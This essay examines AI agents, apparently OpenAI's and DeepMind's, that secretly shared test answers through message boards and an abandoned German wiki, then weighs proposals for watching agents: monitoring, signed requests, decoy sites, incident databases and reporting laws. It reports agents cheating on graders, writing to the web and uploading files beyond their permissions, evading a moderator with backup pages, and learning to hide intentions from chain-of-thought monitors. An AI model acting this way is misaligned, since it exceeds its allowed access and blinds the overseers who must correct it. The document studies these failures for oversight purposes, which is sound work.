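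The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating in DeepMind's experiment. That is probably true of prover-theta, which found the trick alone. But without the library, the other cheats would have had to find the trick themselves or hear about it another way, and it would surely have spread more slowly. All 100 agents had the same channels, so the experiment can't show how a group without them would have behaved. The Next Web reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs, so it was at least not a fluke.

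The experiment also didn't test whether agents with an official channel would stay on it. OpenAI's experience gives some reason to doubt that they would, because the company thinks its agents' improvised boards grew out of training with its official collaboration tool. A developer that provides a channel for some tasks may be teaching its agents to look for one in others. Providing a channel for every task might avoid this, but then agents could copy answers in tests meant to measure what each can do alone. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects developers to face a difficult balance in getting agents to cooperate safely.

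Somebody also has to read an official channel quickly. DeepMind's agents needed 27 minutes to finish the remaining problems, slightly less than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows itself to issue an alert after its monitors find something. The volume can also be huge. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous math problem. No team of people could follow their conversation, so other models would have to do most of the reading.

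### Whether watching drives agents into hiding

Some people see secrecy as the greater danger. Anderson describes the Hugging Face attack as the work of agents that "secretly coordinated", and cites a hacking group that split a campaign among several agents to get past safeguards. In the second case, people chose to evade the safeguards, and reading each agent's work separately might have revealed little.

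Agents may have written openly only because they had no reason not to. Once a developer starts reading their messages and acting on them, the developer may eliminate the readable ones and be left with those it can't read or find. Oversight would then appear to improve even though it had become less effective.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly teach agents to hide their messages. Suppose that 100 agents in a training run break a rule by leaving notes for each other. The developer's monitor catches 90 of them, which get no reward, and misses the other ten, which get full reward. If the monitor missed those ten by chance, the model learns nothing about hiding. But if it missed them because their notes were vaguer, training reinforces vague writing, even if no agent ever decides to deceive anyone.

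#### The board that came back

The return of OpenAI's message board looks at first like good evidence for this view. Less than three days after the rebuilt package store came online, agents had a new board, where they left notes in directory names instead of ordinary files.

But the agents probably used directory names because OpenAI had removed the shared credentials they had been using to save files, and their messages were still in plain English. OpenAI had also cleared the first board as a side effect of the rebuild, so it had not told the agents to stop or penalised them for writing there. Agents can also spread to new places before a channel is closed. OpenAI's timeline records a two-way exchange on a second copy of the package store on 17 June, when the first was still in use. The board's return therefore shows that clearing a channel achieves little if agents still share the service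 underneath it, but it is weak evidence about what agents do when they know that someone is reading.

The German wiki is a slightly better test, because a moderator interfered with agents there while they were active. The agents responded by announcing backup pages that the moderator could read as easily as they could.

#### A penalty on written reasoning

The strongest evidence that oversight can cause hiding comes from an experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, while a second model read its chain of thought. When they penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but still at a significant rate, and it learned to hide its intentions from the monitor.

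A count of open admissions would have overstated the model's improvement. The result concerns a model's private reasoning, not messages between agents. But a model that is penalized for writing something down can avoid the penalty by leaving it out, whoever the text is for.

Models may also be getting better at hiding things, since OpenAI's later research found that some stages of training can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. This doesn't show that monitoring makes models more inclined to hide anything, but greater control makes any incentive to hide more dangerous. A penalty that led an older model only to omit things clumsily might lead a newer one to write a convincing false account.

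#### Who the July agents were hiding from

The July agents provide the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI reports that even when they tried to disguise how they had obtained an answer, they were "highly explicit" about this in their chains of thought. They also seem to have made little effort to thwart human reviewers.

That is reassuring about what monitoring could have caught in July, but less so about the future. The agents tried to mislead the automated grader they expected to check their work. The reason they didn't try to mislead human reviewers may be that they weren't expecting any. On this interpretation, the agents hid things from whoever they thought could lower their score. If developers made human readers or chain-of-thought monitors part of the scoring, agents might start hiding things from them too.

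The DeepMind experiment raises a similar doubt about good behaviour. One whistleblower, prover-phi, guessed that the researchers had planted the open problems to test its alignment. It may have refused to cheat partly because it thought somebody was watching. If so, watching made at least one agent behave better, but we can infer little from its behaviour about what it would do unobserved.

### Reading without penalising

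Much of this disagreement comes from failing to separate reading a model's notes from penalising the model for them. A developer that finds a forbidden note can stop the run, repair the task, close the route the agents used and warn the host, all without penalising the model for what it wrote. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's October post on monitoring also has a section on monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion".

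In practice, the two are hard to separate. An agent that cheats and gets full marks will probably cheat again, and OpenAI found that this had happened in training. The agent that copied a software package, for instance, was rewarded for it. A developer that reads about the cheating but leaves the score unchanged reinforces the behavior.

The developer has several options, all imperfect. It can repair the task so that the cheat no longer works, which creates the least incentive to hide but takes time and fixes only one task. It can discard the runs its monitor catches, but the model still learns from the runs the monitor misses. Or it can penalise the action itself using other evidence, such as a server log showing that the agent saved a file where it shouldn't have. The model might then learn to act in places the log doesn't cover, but it would have less reason to stop writing honestly about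 what it was doing.

OpenAI's August plan includes using "alignment reward models" during training to identify and discourage misaligned behaviour. OpenAI did not specify whether these would score only what agents do or also what they write in their reasoning. Scoring the reasoning could teach models to hide their intentions, as the penalty did in the 2025 experiment.

A developer can also penalise reasoning without meaning to. If it adjusts its training after every bad monitoring report and keeps whichever version of the model triggers the fewest alarms, some of the versions it keeps will be better behaved, but others will just be harder to read. One precaution is to keep at least one monitor out of these decisions and use it only to measure what the others miss. OpenAI now also evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. If a model becomes harder to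 monitor while alarms are falling, the developer should suspect that alarms are falling because the model is hiding more.

Hosts can create the same kind of pressure. When the German wiki's moderator deleted answers, agents that had made backup pages could probably still find the answers there and score better. If those runs were part of training, the deletions may have taught the model to make backups, although the moderator only wanted to clean up the site.

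A direct test would train two groups of agents from the same model on the same tasks, giving each group its own shared file store. Researchers would read the notes agents left in both stores but penalise them only in the second group. If notes disappeared from the second group's store, the researchers could check whether its agents still knew answers they could not have found alone. If they did, the penalty had probably pushed their communication into another channel.

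## Proposals for watching agents across the internet

OpenAI's isolated environments and off switches apply only to its own agents, and outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for how well they work. Since 2024, researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to observe agents from many developers across many sites, sometimes called ecosystem-level observation. The German wiki is a good test of these proposals because its dates are well documented. Agents first wrote there on 24 May 2026, their activity surged on 16 June, and they stopped on 22 June. To do much good, a proposal would have needed to alert someone to the posts within those four weeks.

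### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It recommends studying all three further before requiring them.

An agent identifier is a label that lets recipients of an output know that an AI agent produced it, and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or an extra line in a web request's header, the technical information sent with each request. The company running the agent attaches the label, which can point to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the people responsible for the agent, and its permissions.

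The permissions could have helped most on the German wiki, whose moderator had no way of knowing that OpenAI's agents were not supposed to write to the web. If every request had carried a "read only" label, the wiki's software could have rejected the first edit on 24 May without anybody reading a post. But somebody would first have had to update the nearly abandoned site's software.

A label giving only the developer's name would have helped less. It would have turned a reasonable guess about the developer into something closer to proof, but it would not have made anyone look at the posts. About half of the names on the posts already pointed to OpenAI, and nobody is known to have written to the company.

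Both the company running an agent and a website the agent uses can monitor it in real time without having to store the data afterwards. Chan et al. expected monitoring to work best when an agent breaks a clear rule. OpenAI's rule was clear, but the wiki edits were sent as ordinary requests to read a page, so a simple filter would have let them through.

The paper's suggestion to monitor agents as a group is more promising. One agent that visits an unlikely site may have gone there by mistake, but if hundreds visit the same site, they have probably found something there. OpenAI could have caught this pattern by counting how often its agents contacted each obscure site, quite possibly in late May and almost certainly by 16 June. Outsiders could not have run this check because they could not see all the requests.

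Activity logs would not have stopped the posts, but they let an investigator trace a strange edit to the agent that made it, as long as the logs still exist. Some companies promise business customers not to keep any. Chan et al. noted that Google's version of this promise let the company keep logs for 72 hours, so a host who asked about an odd edit three months later would be too late.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) develops this idea. It recommends what incident reports should include and what records developers and the companies running agents should keep and give investigators on request, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. In September 2026, a rule requiring this could have given investigators the chains of thought that the Nightingale researchers lacked, but only if somebody had found the posts first.

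### Signed web requests

Anyone can forge a plain label, but a digital signature is much harder to forge. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a method for signing web requests in 2024 under the name HTTP Message Signatures. In 2025 it set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt the method for bots and agents. It works like this:

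1. The company running the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its website.
2. For each request, its software takes details such as the destination and the time, and uses the private key to compute a signature from them.
3. The agent's request goes out with the signature and a note of where to find the public key.
4. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

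The check fails if someone changes the signed details or copies the signature onto a request to a different site. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the private key, but not that the agent had permission to do what it did.

OpenAI adopted this method in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web for customers. The investigators traced the wiki posts through names and network addresses, so either the research agents' requests had no signatures or nobody recorded them. Fortune reported that researchers believed these agents had authorised access to the web. OpenAI could therefore have added signatures as the agents' traffic left its systems, where the agents would have had less chance to remove them.

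Signing requests at OpenAI's exit point would not have covered every request. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, some of the agents used Tor, addresses at the hosting companies Amazon and DigitalOcean, and encrypted tunnels through other computers. Requests sent by those routes might have carried no signature. But nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, so signing would probably have covered most of them.

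Signatures would have been most useful on 2 June, when the moderator first removed the agents' posts as spam, 19 days before the first known visit from OpenAI's network. If the wiki had checked signatures and displayed the result, the moderator would have seen that the spam came from OpenAI and known where to complain. But a small site would need new software or an intermediary such as Cloudflare to check signatures.

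In a later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and a different group of co-authors proposed building shared systems around agents as well as changing the agents themselves. These systems would help people trace actions to whoever is responsible, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and undo harm. One proposed system is a "rollback", which would reverse what an agent has done. Combined with signatures, it might have let the moderator remove every edit from one sender in a single step, instead of deleting about 100 pages a day by hand.

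### Testing agents together

Identifiers help people trace individual agents, but the wiki became a problem because agents worked together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had warned about this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report divides failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Collusion means cooperation that people don't want, which fairly describes agents sharing answers to a test.

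A 2025 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which the same foundation funded, proposed neutral sandboxes where models from different companies could interact before they did so in the outside world. The International Telecommunication Union, the network of government AI safety institutes or the industry's Frontier Model Forum could coordinate the tests. The essay also proposed rules for how agents treat one another, and warned that agents in large groups might learn to get around their developers' safeguards.

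OpenAI would not have needed joint testing to find the wiki problem, because all the known agents there were its own. It could have given a few hundred agents the same timed questions and a site they could secretly write to, then checked whether they shared answers. If the agents had shared them, OpenAI would have had a reason to change the task before May. But if the habit of sharing answers developed during training, as OpenAI thinks happened with the package store, a test of an earlier version of the model might have found nothing.

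### Watching places instead of agents

People can also watch the places where agents might leave messages. This doesn't require developers' cooperation, and it can catch agents whose developers aren't watching or don't care. The ideas below mostly come from existing computer security practice.

#### Standing searches

The Nightingale Collective searched once, in late August, for old sites that agents might be able to write to. Somebody could repeat such a search on a schedule, and how often it ran would make a large difference. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. A weekly search at a random point in that week would have prevented about 4,800 of them on average, and a daily search about 10,000. These estimates assume that the agents wrote at a steady pace, that the searcher recognised the problem immediately, and that OpenAI stopped it a day later.

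These figures are optimistic because they assume that the wiki was on the list of sites to search and that the searcher could reach the right person at OpenAI. A search before 16 June would have found little except what looked like spam.

#### A reporting line for hosts

The wiki's moderator was already reading at least some of the posts but had nobody obvious to tell. If a national cybersecurity agency or a nonprofit had run a reporting line, the moderator could have sent it an example, and its staff could then have worked out which developer to contact.

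Of the proposals that focus on places, this line would probably achieve the most for the effort involved. It could have worked soon after 16 June, with one email from the host and an hour or so of an expert's time. It could even have worked on 2 June if the staff had already seen similar lists of links elsewhere. Hosts would have to know the line existed, and it would need a quick way to sort the many complaints about ordinary spam.

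#### Decoy sites

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system set up to attract intruders. An old-looking wiki with no real users would make a good one, because almost any burst of edits would be suspicious and the owner would have no human conversations to sort through. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, has used a server as a honeypot for hackers. The server gave visitors hidden instructions that a language model might follow and timed their replies. In about three months, it recorded more than eight million hacking attempts and only eight possible AI agents.

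A decoy works only if agents choose to use it. If 100 of 20,000 writable sites were decoys and agents picked 23 sites at random, they would have about an 11% chance of using at least one decoy. Agents don't pick at random, so a decoy that was easy to write to might attract more of them. But each decoy is also another place for agents to swap messages, so its owner would need to check it constantly. Decoys could be more useful inside developers' own research networks, where agents have fewer sites to choose from.

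#### Shared traces

Security companies already exchange lists of suspicious addresses and file fingerprints, so that evidence from an attack on one customer helps protect the others. Hosts and researchers could likewise share the names, phrases and methods that agents use. In September, volunteers used the Nightingale team's downloadable data to find more sites within hours.

A register like this could not have identified the first site, but it might have helped people connect separate oddities. For example, urlquery had records of strange requests from March onwards, and the wiki had strange posts from May, but neither looked very important alone. If the register were public, hoaxers could copy the phrases, and a model trained on it might learn which sites had accepted messages. Restricting access would reduce both problems but would exclude the kind of volunteers who found most of the extra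 sites.

### Incident databases

Two well-known public databases recorded the wiki episode, but only after the press had reported it. One belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor detects incidents from clusters of news articles, using a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. The monitor therefore could not have found posts that no journalist had written about.

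Its machine-written summaries also contain serious mistakes. The posts began in May 2026, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts the events in "spring 2024", and a second OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), says they began in May 2023. The news reports probably said "this spring" and a language model filled in the wrong year.

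A third entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), treats the wiki incident and the attack on Hugging Face as one event, although the Nightingale researchers believe that different groups of agents were responsible. Someone counting incidents by year from these summaries could find one in 2023, another in 2024 and a third that combines two incidents. The OECD labels the summaries as AI-generated and warns that they don't represent its official views, but the dates are still unusable.

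The AI Incident Database, which has human editors, did better. Its entry, *Incident 1668*, names its editor, links to the Nightingale report and gives the date as 24 May 2026. The entry isn't perfect either, since it lists the wiki both among those harmed and among the AI systems involved. Its three sources are two news reports and a response from OpenAI, so it too was written after the event.

That database could still help with less publicised cases, because once it has recorded an incident, people can submit a "variant", a similar event that nobody has reported elsewhere. The owner of another old wiki could have submitted one from September onwards. For the German wiki, the databases could only make the story easier to find later.

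### Duties to report

A legal duty to report could make a developer pass on what its staff had found. Employees at OpenAI very probably saw the wiki in late June, more than two months before the company acknowledged the incident. But such a duty would not by itself make anyone read an agent's posts.

#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from an accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Nolan gives them as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, which is compatible with Nolan's account.

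The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If that was 21 June, when visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the wiki, a five-day deadline would have expired on 26 June and a fifteen-day deadline on 6 July, both before the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only after the press did.

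OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki. The Next Web points out that a dormant site full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into the code's categories. Even a prompt report would have gone to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the wiki's host might not have heard of it.

#### The United States

Nolan reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far would not have covered them and should be expanded. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it mainly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, but OpenAI classed the wiki posts as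 misalignment instead.

Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer.

Congress has considered reporting duties throughout the year. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. It was introduced on 25 June, three days after the agents stopped editing the wiki. Such a duty could easily fail to cover the wiki edits, since posting text on an old website is hardly a dangerous capability. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, including one that would require incident reporting and outside audits.

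By December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The wiki agents were running inside OpenAI, so a check at release would have come too late.
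- The revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations to check models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the wiki problem. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the Act would make incident reporting mandatory, with civil penalties for violations. But a case like the wiki's could again go unreported if the definition of an incident requires serious harm. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a host could perhaps claim for the hours spent cleaning up. Claims from a hundred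 organisations might get a developer's attention, even though one wiki's claim would be tiny.

Even under this bill, evaluators might have missed the agents if the agents were still in training, because a test before internal use comes after most of the training. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028.

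#### OpenAI's own framework

On 16 September, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki incident, OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case, which the safety and alignment teams then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, will take longer.

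If an employee had flagged the wiki on 22 June and the teams had immediately put it on the fastest track, the public would have learned about it around 30 June. On the twelve-day track, the public would have learned around 9 July, as the attack on Hugging Face began. But the wiki belonged to a third party, so it might well have been put on the slow track. Outsiders would then wait longest in the cases where they most need to know. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before finishing an investigation, which would help if it did so routinely.

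The six reports show that a developer can reveal incidents outsiders would struggle to find. In one case, agents working together uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it, despite instructions to use only local files. In two others, in October and January, models uploaded files to public hosts without asking the user. The October case became public about eleven months later.

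The framework relies on employees speaking up. An employee who loses an argument for making a case public can appeal to senior leadership. But according to Nolan, unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. If the employees were right, their appeals under the framework would go to the same group that wanted silence. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its voluntary reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

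### Objections to wider watching

#### People share these sites

Watching a public site for agents also means watching the people who use it. The Nightingale report warns readers that the German wiki publicly logs every visitor's address. The researchers used those logs to spot OpenAI's visits, but the logs could also expose anyone else who looked at the site. They also rebuilt pages that the moderator had deleted. That was reasonable for agents' posts, but an ongoing search that did it everywhere would recover things people had deleted because they regretted them.

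To address this, the Nightingale team tried to redact personal information and left ordinary visitors' activity out of its published data. A standing search could be even more cautious by counting edits, opening a page only when the count jumps, and keeping nothing from sites where it finds no agents.

Labels and logs raise a similar problem, because an agent's activity can reveal a lot about the person it works for. Chan and co-authors suggest varying how much detail people can see and how many records they can open. For example, a regulator might see totals by default and names only after showing a strong need. They point out that the US commodities regulator already collects identifying information from traders above a certain size.

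Privacy is a much weaker objection when a developer reads its own research agents' messages. The wiki agents were looking up public statistics for a test, not handling a customer's email.

#### Power for whoever watches

If websites admit only agents with approved identifiers, whoever approves the identifiers gains a lot of power. Chan worries that people could be stuck with approved agents that don't suit their needs. A small developer might have to pay for approval, or an approved company might insist on keeping intrusive logs. Large cloud companies could also become watchers, but because a few of them dominate the market, watching their customers would mean watching much of society.

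Chan and co-authors suggest starting with voluntary standards and free certification, modeled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. Signed requests help a little, since anyone can publish a key without asking permission. But each site still has to decide which keys to trust, and small sites will probably leave that decision to a large intermediary. Certifiers can also make mistakes, as when a Croatian authority wrongly issued certificates for Cloudflare's address.

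One way to limit this power is to require identifiers only where the stakes are high, such as at banks or laboratories that handle pathogens. That requirement would not have covered the wiki, which nobody would have considered high-risk.

#### Agents without identifiers

Identifiers are poor protection against people who want to hide their agents, such as criminals. Anyone can run an agent on their own computer without an identifier, and the agent can imitate a person's browsing, which makes it hard for a site to tell that the identifier is missing.

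Signatures would still have been useful on the wiki, because OpenAI had no apparent reason to hide its research agents from a programmers' forum. If most large developers signed their agents' requests, investigators could quickly attribute that traffic and concentrate on the rest. But sites might then treat all unsigned traffic as suspicious, including traffic from people who use Tor for good reasons. Searches of public pages avoid this problem because investigators check what was written rather than whether it was signed.

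#### Hosts with no staff

Most of these proposals need a host to install something, check something or send a report. The sites most useful to agents often had nobody doing any of these things. DseWiki at least had an active moderator, but the teacher's chemistry wiki probably had nobody looking after it.

Software makers and hosting companies could take over some of the work. A wiki program could close anonymous editing after a year with no human edits, or email the owner when edits suddenly increase. Leitner hosts six of the affected wikis, so one such change could have protected all six. But old sites rarely install updates, and many no longer have anyone who would read the email. For those sites, a developer or an outside searcher has to notice the edits first.

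### Developers, hosts, independent bodies and states

Four kinds of watcher could take on this work, and they differ in what they can see and why they would look:

| Watcher | Access | Incentive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own agents' requests, actions and written reasoning | Avoiding harm and penalties, but also delays and bad publicity | Computing and staff time for every run |
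| Host | Everything on its own site | Keeping the site usable | Often a volunteer's evenings |
| Independent body | Public pages, plus whatever a developer agrees to share | Finding problems is its purpose | Searching many sites with little money |
| State | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public safety and political pressure | Expert staff, and years of lawmaking |

Of these, only the developer could have caught the wiki agents on 11 May, when they first tried to edit a public site. It can also stop them. But it has a reason not to report problems, since doing so may delay a model or embarrass the company. A host's interests are clearer, but it can only defend its own site.

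Independent bodies found the wiki and made it public, which is a strong point in their favour. They can publish what they find in public traces without asking a developer, but they lose much of that independence once they need internal records. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents*, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access and have to weigh how critical to be. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review of the Hugging Face attack to a plane crash inquiry where somebody has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages.

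Governments can solve the access problem because they can compel cooperation. According to The Next Web, 15 US states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. But governments mostly act after someone else has found a problem. Giving them routine access to agents' records would also create the surveillance risk that worries Chan.

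The most practical arrangement would require the developer to read its agents' activity, give hosts an easy way to report what they see, and give an independent body a legal right to check both. The legal right matters more than which body holds it. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor that a developer selects and pays could face the same pressure as METR, unless the law also guarantees it access to the records and lets it publish what it finds.
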